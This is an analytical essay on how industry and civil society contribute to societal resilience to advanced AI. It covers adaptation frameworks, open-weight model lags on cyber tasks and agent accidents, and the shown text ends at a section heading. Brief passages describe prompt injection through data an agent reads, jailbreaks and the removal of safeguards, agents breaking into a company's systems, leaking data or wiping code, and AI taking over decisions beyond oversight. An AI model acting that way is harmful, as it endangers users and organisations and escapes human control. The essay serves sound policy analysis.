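# The roles of industry and civil society in societal resilience to advanced AI

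## What resilience to AI means and who provides it

Societal resilience to advanced AI is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms connected with AI systems. A shock may be sudden, such as a wave of cyberattacks or the failure of a model on which thousands of firms rely, or it could build over months, as job losses might. Ecologists, disaster planners and climate researchers used the concept of resilience before people in AI policy took it up in the 2020s, when they began to ask what happens after the safeguards inside a model fail or someone removes them.

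Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers build a model into a product or service for others, whether or not they trained the model. Adopters, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers, use AI in their own work. Governments legislate, prosecute, fund research and run some of the infrastructure. Civil society means organised actors outside government and profit-making business, such as charities, unions, professional bodies, independent researchers and volunteer software projects. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a software firm that sells an AI assistant and lets its own accountants use it is both a deployer and an adopter.

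### Two definitions

The definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report groups resilience measures by what each does during or after a shock. In a cyberattack, multi-factor authentication and regular searches for weaknesses help an organisation resist. Splitting its network into segments helps it absorb a break-in, because staff can shut off the infected part while backup systems carry out the essential work. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Incident reports to a qualified body and incentives to invest in security help it and others adapt before the next attack.

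An organisation can do all of this without having trained a model, and none of it is new. Bengio and colleagues took their examples from risks that predate AI and found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work when AI is part of the threat.

The glossary of the same report omits "resist" and defines resilience as only the ability to absorb, adapt and recover. This looks like a drafting error, but it affects whether prevention counts as resilience. Bengio and colleagues list third-party audits that flag risks before deployment as a "resist" measure. If an audit that keeps a dangerous model off the market counts as resilience, the term starts to cover most of AI safety.

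Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define resilience more narrowly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, as a society's capacity to adapt to AI. By adaptation they mean reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They acknowledge in a footnote that resilience has other standard meanings. They model their approach on climate policy, where cutting emissions limits warming and flood walls reduce the harm from the warming that still happens. Under this definition, an audit that changes which models reach the public is useful but doesn't count as adaptation.

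A country can be resilient under one definition but not the other. If its waterworks still run on hand-turned valves, a cyberattack would barely affect its water supply, so Bengio and colleagues could call it resilient to that threat. Bernardi and colleagues could not if nobody in the country can spot a new danger, weigh the possible responses and carry one out. The definitions also use "adapt" differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it means changing a system so that the next shock does less damage, while Bernardi and colleagues would also count filtering spam and compensating victims. For general use, Bengio and colleagues' broader definition seems better, because a hospital that keeps its wards open through an attack has done something valuable even if nobody learns from it. Bernardi and colleagues' narrower definition is more useful for working out who should do what.

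### From a trained model to a stolen blueprint

To find where adaptation can happen, Bernardi and colleagues traced harm back through a causal chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. One of their examples, given below with a few details added, is a spear-phishing attack (a deceptive message written for a particular target) on an arms manufacturer.

A developer trains a general-purpose model that can write fluent, well-informed emails (development). People get access to it through a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines (diffusion). A criminal uses the model to write emails to engineers at a weapons manufacturer, each including details of the recipient's job (use). One engineer types her password into a false login page, and the criminal copies confidential designs for a weapon (initial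 harm). He sells them to a foreign state, which builds the weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result (impact).

Measures at the first two steps modify capabilities or access to them, while adaptation begins at the third step. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. Defence lowers the chance that harmful use succeeds when it does occur, and remedy limits the resulting harm if it succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues assigned most of their measures to companies or governments; the roles of deployers and civil society follow from what those organisations control.

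| Step | Kind of measure | What could help in this case | Who could act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Capability modification | Train the model to refuse requests for deceptive messages | Frontier developer |
| Diffusion | Capability modification | Release the model in stages; cut off customers who break the terms of service | Frontier developer, deployer |
| Use | Avoidance | Keep engineers' names and contact details off public pages; prosecute phishing gangs | Manufacturer, government |
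| Initial harm | Defence | Flag suspect mail; train staff; require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files | Manufacturer, deployer of the mail service, volunteer projects that maintain filters, professional bodies that teach security |
| Impact | Remedy | Plant false designs among the real ones; give engineers with the relevant know-how less reason to work for the foreign buyer | Manufacturer, government |

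Bernardi and colleagues classify prosecution as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because they are concerned with how the prospect of a penalty deters future criminals.

The manufacturer appears in every row from use onwards, and would even if it had never bought an AI product. If it has bought one, the attacker has another way in. An AI agent, an AI system set up to plan and use tools over many steps, may read the company's mail for its staff, and the attacker's email could then work without fooling the engineer. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that attackers can hide instructions in any data an agent processes, and that the agent may follow them because it fails to tell them apart from its user's request.

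Where each step begins is partly a matter of choice. Bernardi and colleagues advise fixing the use, harm or impact of interest first, then working out the other steps around it. A companion essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the same chain to spear phishing used for a financial scam. The initial harm is again a stolen credential, but the victim has lost money, so the remedy becomes insurance or a compensation scheme, and an insurer takes the role that a defence ministry would have in the arms manufacturer example. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the chain to an unintended harm, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because doing so looks efficient, until nobody can oversee the decisions that matter most.

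An invented example shows how society can reduce the harm from an AI model while the model itself is held fixed. Suppose that criminals send 200 targeted messages a year to the manufacturers of one region, that 1 in 100 messages leads to a break-in, and that each break-in costs society £3 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × £3 million, or £6 million a year. If a cheap model then lets the criminals send ten times as many messages, the loss rises to £60 million. Now suppose that deterrence halves the number of messages, better filters halve the success rate, and decoys and quick repairs halve the damage from each break-in. The loss falls to 1,000 × 0.005 × £1.5 million, or £7.5 million, which is close to the original £6 million.

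The multiplication somewhat overstates how much adaptation helps. Criminals whose messages are blocked by a good filter rewrite them. A model that makes messages easier to produce may well make them more convincing too, so the success rate could rise along with the volume. Three separate halvings would also be hard to achieve for organisations that mostly don't talk to one another.

### The adaptation cycle

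Since attackers change their methods and models keep improving, no set of measures stays effective for long. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle that a society must keep repeating. The society identifies, forecasts and assesses the risks that AI creates or worsens, then identifies and assesses possible responses. It implements the responses that look worthwhile, measures how well they work, and begins again by assessing the risk that remains.

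For phishing, the assessment would draw on information held by different organisations. A frontier developer can test how persuasively its model writes before release, and a deployer can see how customers use the product. The manufacturers know who broke in and what the break-in cost, but others lack that information if a manufacturer doesn't share it. Choosing a response then takes research, for example into whether staff training lowers phishing's success rate enough to justify the working hours, or whether the money would do more good spent on a second approval for sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues suggest controlled trials, natural experiments and modelling for such questions. Somebody then has to put the measure in place, and somebody has to check whether break-ins fell, so that the people in charge can expand, change or drop it.

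They expect implementation to be the main difficulty. People may not know about the risk or the remedy, institutions may lack the money, skills or authority to act, and some problems require several countries to cooperate. Measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its dangers were widely understood. They think AI is harder still because it changes fast, its effects could be very large, and the path from a use of AI to a harm is often indirect. The AI Cyber Challenge is a more hopeful case. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

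No single organisation runs the whole cycle, so *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines resilience as a collective capacity, with each institution performing one or more parts. The weak points are likely to be the handovers between institutions. For example, a developer may learn in March what its new model can do, while the manufacturers first hear of it from a break-in in September. Society then adapts six months late, even if every participant did its own part competently.

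### An attempt at measurement: Australia

If resilience is a capacity, we should be able to measure how much of it a country has. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, using a method from disaster research in which researchers define a few underlying qualities that can't be observed directly and pick measurable indicators to stand in for each.

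The first quality is vulnerability, the structural and background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a given risk. For cyberattacks, one indicator is the share of the population that uses the internet, which approximates reliance on digital services. The second quality is coping capacity, the resources and systems for absorbing, responding to and recovering from a shock in its immediate aftermath. An indicator for cyberattacks is how quickly and widely organisations install security patches. The third quality is adaptive capacity, the policies and other interventions used to plan for risks, adjust to them and reduce them over the medium and long term. An indicator for cyberattacks is the future supply of newly trained security specialists.

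The categories overlap, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated it cleanly from coping, but dropped the idea because they saw no practical way to measure that harm. They also note a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and adaptation, which may mean replacing it. For example, a manufacturer that restores its old mail system within the hour has coped well, but it may also have restored the system's weakness.

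They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. On vulnerability to cyberattack, 97.1% of Australians use the internet, and 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyber incident, against an OECD average of 19.53%. On coping capacity, the country has a national centre that responds to incidents around the clock. They had only a proxy for the number of security professionals, which was the 1.8 million Australian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the 19th-highest total in the world. On adaptive capacity, 70% of businesses said they take preventive measures, and the International Telecommunication Union placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

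Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether these figures describe a resilient country, because they had no definition of an ideal or adequate state and no scores for other countries on the same framework. Many of their sources were rankings, which don't show whether a country is prepared, since it can rank fifth in the world when the whole world is unprepared. Some figures could indicate either more or less resilience. A high rate of reported incidents, for example, may mean that there are more attacks or that businesses are better at noticing them. A GitHub account is weak evidence that its owner could help a hospital in an emergency. The data on chemical and biological risks also had some odd entries, including a B-minus for Australia against a NATO standard, credited to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model.

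The 15% figure is the exception. It is easy to read as bad news because the Australian government had already said what its agencies must do, so there was a standard to fall short of. Sure enough, government security practice is among the few areas in which Gandhi and colleagues felt able to say that Australia might improve. Their framework probably needs agreed minimum standards more than it needs further indicators, and setting those is a political decision as much as a statistical one. They themselves call it a preliminary input to planning. (Simons and colleagues have since reworked it to assess single companies.)

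### Resilience of what, and to what

The question "how resilient is Australia?" is incomplete unless it specifies which system and which disturbance. In 2001 the ecologists Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, defined resilience as the amount of disturbance a system can tolerate before it moves into a different state under different controlling processes. Their subtitle, "Resilience of What to What?", applies to AI with little change. Simons and colleagues likewise insist that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. Gandhi and colleagues chose their cyber indicators with deliberate attacks in mind, but they also recall that in 2021, without any attack, Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days and disrupted public health messages during a pandemic. A country could score well on patching and incident response and be just as exposed to a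 foreign company's decision to withdraw a service.

The "of what" matters at least as much. The arms manufacturer in the earlier example could lock out the intruder within hours, restore every system from backup, lose no orders and claim on its insurance. By the usual standards of business continuity, it would be a resilient firm. But a foreign state would still have the designs, and the resulting harm would fall on soldiers and civilians and appear nowhere in the company's accounts. The firm would have done everything its shareholders could ask without making society resilient.

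An organisation can also recover from a disruption and still serve the public poorly if it depends on something that has not recovered. Bengio and colleagues cite New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work, and flights continued to run late.

Financial incentives explain some of the gap between a firm's resilience and society's. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of resilience spread widely, so each party tends to invest less than would be good for everyone. The manufacturer will readily pay for backups because it gets the benefit. Planting false designs on its own servers is a nuisance for its engineers and mainly protects other people, so the manufacturer will probably do it only if a government pays for it or requires it.

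Much of what people now call AI resilience concerns only individual firms. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), for example, proposes that companies extend their existing continuity planning to the AI systems they depend on. They would use the "impact tolerances" they already maintain, which are limits on how much disruption to an important service is acceptable. These limits define how much resilience is enough for a company, a standard that Gandhi and colleagues lacked for a country. The proposal focuses on companies' dependence on AI and covers attackers' use of it in less depth, although it cites a May 2026 warning from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled human practitioner. A bank could therefore follow the framework fully and still have most of its work on defending against attacks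 left to do.

In 2026 "resilience" has become a very loose term. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered views from more than 50 experts, who did not fully agree. For people who work on backup and recovery, it means restoring a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something. For security teams it means managing each agent as a new kind of identity, for governance teams it means having proof to show a regulator, and for infrastructure teams it means not being trapped by one model's outages or prices. The article is a journalist's round-up, not a systematic survey, and many of those quoted sell products in the area. Still, all four meanings concern a company's own operations, and the loss of the manufacturer's designs to a foreign state would not count as a failure under any of them once the computers were running again.

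The vagueness extends to some very large funding commitments. ITPro describes a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation as money for societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues describe a pledge of the same size as going to causes "including technical solutions to AI resilience", which leaves open how much of it will pay for resilience. Simons and colleagues worry that the term could become an "empty buzzword", and they note that technology companies have used it to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. They also object that talk of resilience can make a technology's arrival sound inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust.

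## Whether society should prepare for harms that developers fail to prevent

Bernardi and colleagues argue that developers can't prevent harm themselves for long, or without giving up a good deal, because capabilities spread as the cost of producing them falls, safeguards on models fail or are removed, and restrictions on models block good uses along with bad ones. They conclude that society has to adapt, as well as try to control what models can do and who gets them. If developers could prevent the harm themselves, the objection that resilience leaves the public to clean up after them would be decisive.

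### The three premises

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time as algorithms and chips improve. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore have to supervise more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps one day private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be both impractical and undesirable. They concede that rules for whichever models are the most capable at the time may stay workable for longer, but such rules would stop covering models with a given capability once more advanced models overtook them.

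Any one of several failures can leave a model without effective safeguards. The French developer Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, and people without the weights can often get around them with a carefully written prompt, known as a jailbreak. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did onto the open internet a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Some countries may require safeguards by law, but others will probably stay permissive, and a voluntary pledge binds only the company that makes it.

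As for the third premise, a model that refuses questions about virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and disease researchers. Open release poses the same dilemma on a larger scale. It lets outsiders study models and spreads power beyond a few firms, but it has already helped people produce fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

If the first two premises hold, some harm will get past developers whatever they do, and society can only choose whether to prepare for it. The third premise would hold even if every safeguard worked. It is a reason to prefer adaptation, because a society that can cope with a capability needn't ban it, but none of the three premises shows that adaptation works.

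### How long a capability stays with its developer

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without the training cost that Bernardi and colleagues wrote about. The first premise therefore depends heavily on how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones, whose weights stay with their developers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the statistical resamples. If the open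 model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models are not catching up on this measure.

The same data support the older point about cost. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as much computing to train as the original GPT-4, and it scores about 20 points higher. For comparison, the gap between the best open and closed models averaged 8 points in early 2026.

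The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cyberattacks in particular. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested from early to late 2025. The models attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Relative to closed models, GLM-5.2 did better on the short tasks than on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so the 4-to-7-month range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is.

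AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber, but about six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, includes a newer estimate, from October 2026, for the successor model GLM-5.3. This estimate suggests that either the narrowing AISI saw has stopped or the two methods differ.

| What the testers measured | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
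| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | Varies by day | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| General capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
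| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; fell below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Index of cyber capability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

These lags in months don't measure how much more the leading model can do, and when the frontier moves quickly, a four-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber than the strongest closed American models, even though it had caught up with the closed models of February. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Early evidence suggests they haven't yet. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide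 margin*, AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

The benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be nearer eight. AISI tested models on networks with no active defenders. It also warns against generalising from cyber to other capabilities, so its figures don't show when an open model could help someone make a pathogen.

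The first premise still holds, because a hospital that has to replace its computers gains little from having eight months instead of four. AISI also found that the open models mostly complied with requests, and that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused, repeating the attempt a few times was enough to get its help. At list prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Opus models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

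### The case from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also recommend resilience, but from what looks like the opposite premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will shape this transformation.

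Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products, and think each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex hospital tool, made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, missed two thirds of cases. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which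 predicts sepsis well but doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed it.

They also argue that better safeguards won't remove the need for defences elsewhere, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing attack, because the plan to use the email to steal a password exists only in the attacker's own software. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training don't depend on knowing who wrote the message.

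Their case also rests on uncertainty. Experts disagree about whether AI will remain a tool under human control or become much harder to contain, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the matter soon. They also reject using probability estimates of catastrophe to guide policy, since there is no record of similar events to base them on. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. Their examples include early warning systems, technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press. They concede that some measures they favour, such as open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

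The apparent conflict with Bernardi and colleagues comes mostly from the word "diffusion". They use it to mean availability, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean actual use, including the changes in habits and organisations that make a tool useful. A model can be available on every download site within six months and still take twenty years to change how hospitals work. Fast availability and slow adoption are worse together than either is alone, because the frictions that slow adoption, such as safety testing, regulation and staff retraining, apply to hospitals and banks but barely to criminals, who can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to worry less about sudden mass unemployment but more about cyberattacks, since defenders adopt more slowly than attackers.

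The limited evidence from 2026 fits this division. Simons and colleagues find a common theme in reports by Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and Deloitte: companies struggle to expand their use of AI agents because of governance and organisational limits, not technical ones. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though consultancies also sell help with these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on cybersecurity looks weaker than it did in 2025. They argued that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, but cautioned that this balance might change. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could use them to find flaws that users were still exposed to.

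### Where adaptation may fail

The adaptation cycle depends on seeing what went wrong and improving, which works for phishing but not for irreversible harms such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks may do irreversible damage if they run unchecked even for a short time. Their example is a major disruption to the labour market, which could lead to mass discontent and instability that are harder to deal with than the initial job losses. For the most extreme cases, their framework offers little once harm has begun. If AI systems have taken over important decisions and are making them badly, they suggest that government agencies could remove those systems from power, much as competition authorities intervene against companies, but this would work only if the agencies still had power over the systems.

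Adaptation can help against catastrophe because much of it happens before any harm does. Screening purchases of dangerous biological materials would hinder bioterrorists whether or not they had used AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the best place to stop them. Safeguards on a model can also fail, so it would be odd to rely on them alone when a single failure is fatal. But other defences must also work the first time, which is a reason to limit access to dangerous AI capabilities while people build and test those defences.

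Attackers may also have a lasting advantage in some domains, because they need only one way in. Imagine a company with 50 systems connected to the internet, each of which is up to date 98% of the time. The chance that all 50 are up to date at once is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so an attacker who can easily check them all will usually find an opening. If AI tools help the company raise each system's figure to 99.8%, the chance that all 50 are up to date rises to about 90%. (The calculation treats the systems as independent, which real ones seldom are.) A modest improvement in routine maintenance can therefore remove much of the attacker's advantage.

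Defenders can pursue that improvement with the same models. They can search their own systems for flaws before anyone else does, as Google does when it uses language models to test open-source software. They may also get the best models first, during the adaptation buffer described in later sections. Open-weight models can help too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The same article quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

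Both men may be right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face employs AI engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, which few hospitals could do. Narayanan and Kapoor advise measuring the balance between attack and defence separately in each domain. Because defenders' abilities differ, it may make sense to measure it separately for each kind of defender as well.

The hospital's difficulty also illustrates a more general problem, that institutions adjust more slowly than capabilities grow. Suppose that a hospital needs twelve months to pay for, test and install a replacement for its old patient-records system, and starts work the day a closed model appears that can break into the old one. If an open-weight model can do the same four to seven months later, the hospital will be exposed to anyone who downloads that model for five to eight months, or for longer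 if, like most hospitals, it does not start work immediately.

One argument for preparing is that institutions don't need a new response to every new AI model. An offline backup works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a hospital could have made one years ago. Institutions can also move quickly after a crisis. After the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, American markets introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. But only a handful of exchanges had to change, and they were well equipped to do so. The argument is much less convincing for labour law or school curricula, where thousands of institutions have to change and there is no equivalent of an offline backup.

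### Who acts and who pays

The complaint about shifted responsibility concerns real costs as well as rhetoric. Suppose a developer could prevent a class of attacks with a safeguard that costs £10 million but doesn't, and 2,000 hospitals each spend £50,000 on defending themselves. The attacks fail either way, so adaptation has worked if we only count successful attacks. But society has spent £100 million instead of £10 million, and the hospitals have paid all of it.

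Simons and colleagues reply partly by appealing to what "resilience" means. Ecologists and social scientists have never used the word only for enduring hardship. They also use it for changing institutions so that people have better access to resources in the next crisis, which may well involve taking something from whoever caused the last one. More practically, Simons and colleagues study what the firms that deploy AI agents add to or subtract from everyone else's ability to cope, which treats resilience as something a company can fail to provide.

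The definition alone won't help much, because a company that wants to use the word in its weaker sense will go on doing so. I think a better defence is to separate who must act from who must pay. Only the hospital can install its backups, but that doesn't mean it should pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to the arts and journalism, which they say AI has harmed, and suggest that governments consider funding them by taxing AI companies. Adaptation also doesn't have to fall on the victims. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits, which restrict drivers.

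The remaining objection is that a developer has less reason to avoid causing damage if it expects others to absorb it, so better defences could lead to riskier releases. Bernardi and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky deployment decisions, but that principle needs liability, taxation or regulation to back it up.

### More time as well as more preparation

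If institutions are too slow, one could try to speed them up or slow AI down. The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* represents the view that society needs more time as well as more preparation. Bernardi and colleagues accept a mild form of this view, recommending that companies release frontier models in stages to give society longer to adapt.

The value of extra time depends on whether open-weight developers also slow down and on when preparation starts. In the hospital example, suppose that frontier developers slow down so that the dangerous closed model appears in July instead of January. If open-weight developers fall back by six months too, and the hospital still starts its replacement in January, it will be exposed for two months at most. If it waits until July to start, it will be exposed for five to eight months, the same as without the delay. If open-weight developers don't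 slow down, their model will still arrive between May and August. The hospital may then get no warning from the closed model, because the open one might come first.

The case for pacing depends on whether defenders use the extra time and whether developers who trail the leaders also slow down. Trailing developers are more likely to slow down if they rely on the leaders' work, for example by training on the outputs of closed models.

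Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the proposal's premise. They think both benefits and risks come mainly from how people use AI, so they don't regard the speed of progress in AI methods as directly relevant to its impact. They also think that limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce and make society brittle, because its safety then depends on the limits holding. Their argument is persuasive for most of the economy. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a tool, a six-month delay in the underlying model makes little difference. The argument is less persuasive where an attacker can use a new capability on the day it appears, because delaying the capability then directly postpones the harm.

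### Necessary or sufficient

A single leaked model, or a single developer that releases a model without safeguards, is enough to make adaptation necessary, because the capability can't then be recalled. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Adaptation would still be necessary, though less urgent, if the lag were three years rather than four months.

The claim that adaptation is sufficient is far stronger. It would require a workable defence against every serious harm. The right organisations would have to be able to afford each defence and install it before the capability spreads, and it would have to work the first time if the harm is irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues don't make this claim. They say that adaptation can't guarantee zero harm, and their main worry about their paper is that readers will take it as a call to do less about the models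 themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer, since they think that, with limited exceptions, attempts to restrict access make society less resilient in the long run. But they support transparency requirements for developers, and they think that training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers.

Someone can accept the case for adaptation in full and still want stricter rules for frontier developers. Someone who expects prevention to succeed still has reason to pay for a hospital's backups, because they also help against ordinary ransomware. The two sides disagree mainly about harms that have no cheap, general defence. For those harms, the first question is whether anyone can build such a defence before the dangerous capability becomes widely available.

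## How business adoption changes exposure to harm

Many of the organisations that defenders want to protect are adopting AI in their own work. If a hospital pharmacy hands its drug ordering from a pharmacist to an AI agent, it can run short for new reasons. The agent may misread a stock record, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a supplier's email, or stop working because its developer has withdrawn the model. After two years on other duties, the pharmacist may no longer know what the wards use in a week, which would make it harder for her to step in. Simons and colleagues make a similar point about companies that supply agents, arguing that wider deployment exposes more people to a technology's failures and that their dependence on it makes later failures worse.

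Adoption can also reduce exposure. Staff who have worked with an AI agent for a year have already caught some minor mistakes and tightened its permissions, so they know which of its outputs to check. They may also be able to use AI in defence, as Hugging Face's engineers did against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A pharmacy that avoids AI gains none of this experience, and criminals can still use AI against it.

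Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether small failures stay small and whether somebody can still do the work by hand.

### How small faults become accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems turn minor faults into disasters even when the staff are competent. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can work out at the time. In one of Perrow's examples, two failures together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that processes run fast and can't be turned off, failed parts can't be isolated, and there is no other safe way to keep production going. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, so its mishaps rarely spread. Perrow thought that some accidents were inevitable in systems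 with both properties, and that each added safety device might create new interactions.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) applies this account to AI agents. Firms are putting agents into systems that are often already complex and tightly coupled, and the agents act faster than people can intervene.

An invented case shows how such an accident might unfold. A scanner in a car factory's warehouse breaks and wrongly shows that there are no brake pads left. The factory's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000. A safety check compares every order with the stock records, but those records come from the same scanner, so the order passes. The supplier's AI agent accepts it within seconds and reserves pads that other factories were expecting, so their agents order early. The first factory's payment system then detects the unusual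 spending and freezes all purchases, including steel the factory needs that afternoon. The few remaining purchasing staff can't tell which orders are real, and production stops.

The factory could easily prevent a repeat by giving the safety check its own source of data. But on Perrow's account, the next accident would probably involve a different combination of faults. A more general remedy is to loosen the coupling. Jackson suggests limiting how many orders an agent can place per hour, narrowing its permissions, monitoring it for unusual behaviour and keeping a way to work without it. With a cap of 200 brake pads an hour, the order would have taken 25 hours to complete, which might have given someone time to check the shelf.

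These measures cost money and slow work down, and firms often buy agents for their speed. Jackson acknowledges that some of the most valuable uses of AI need tight coupling and fast responses. A firm will therefore be tempted to drop the measures as wasteful after a year with few incidents.

Perrow's theory has limits as a forecast, because he called such accidents normal to mean that they follow from a system's structure, not that they happen often. Jackson's argument needs them to be fairly frequent or damaging, and his evidence for this is news reports, such as those of agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. He describes the damage so far as relatively modest and mostly confined to the people and organisations that caused the incidents. He also suggests that AI may depart from Perrow's pattern, in which two components have to fail together, because an agent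 can cause failures elsewhere by following apparently clear instructions in an unexpected way.

Jackson also draws on a more hopeful tradition of infrastructure research, which found that good managers expect errors, keep the most important processes within set limits, and widen those limits only as they learn more about the system. The pharmacy, for example, might let the agent order bandages for six months before letting it order insulin.

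### How far adoption has gone

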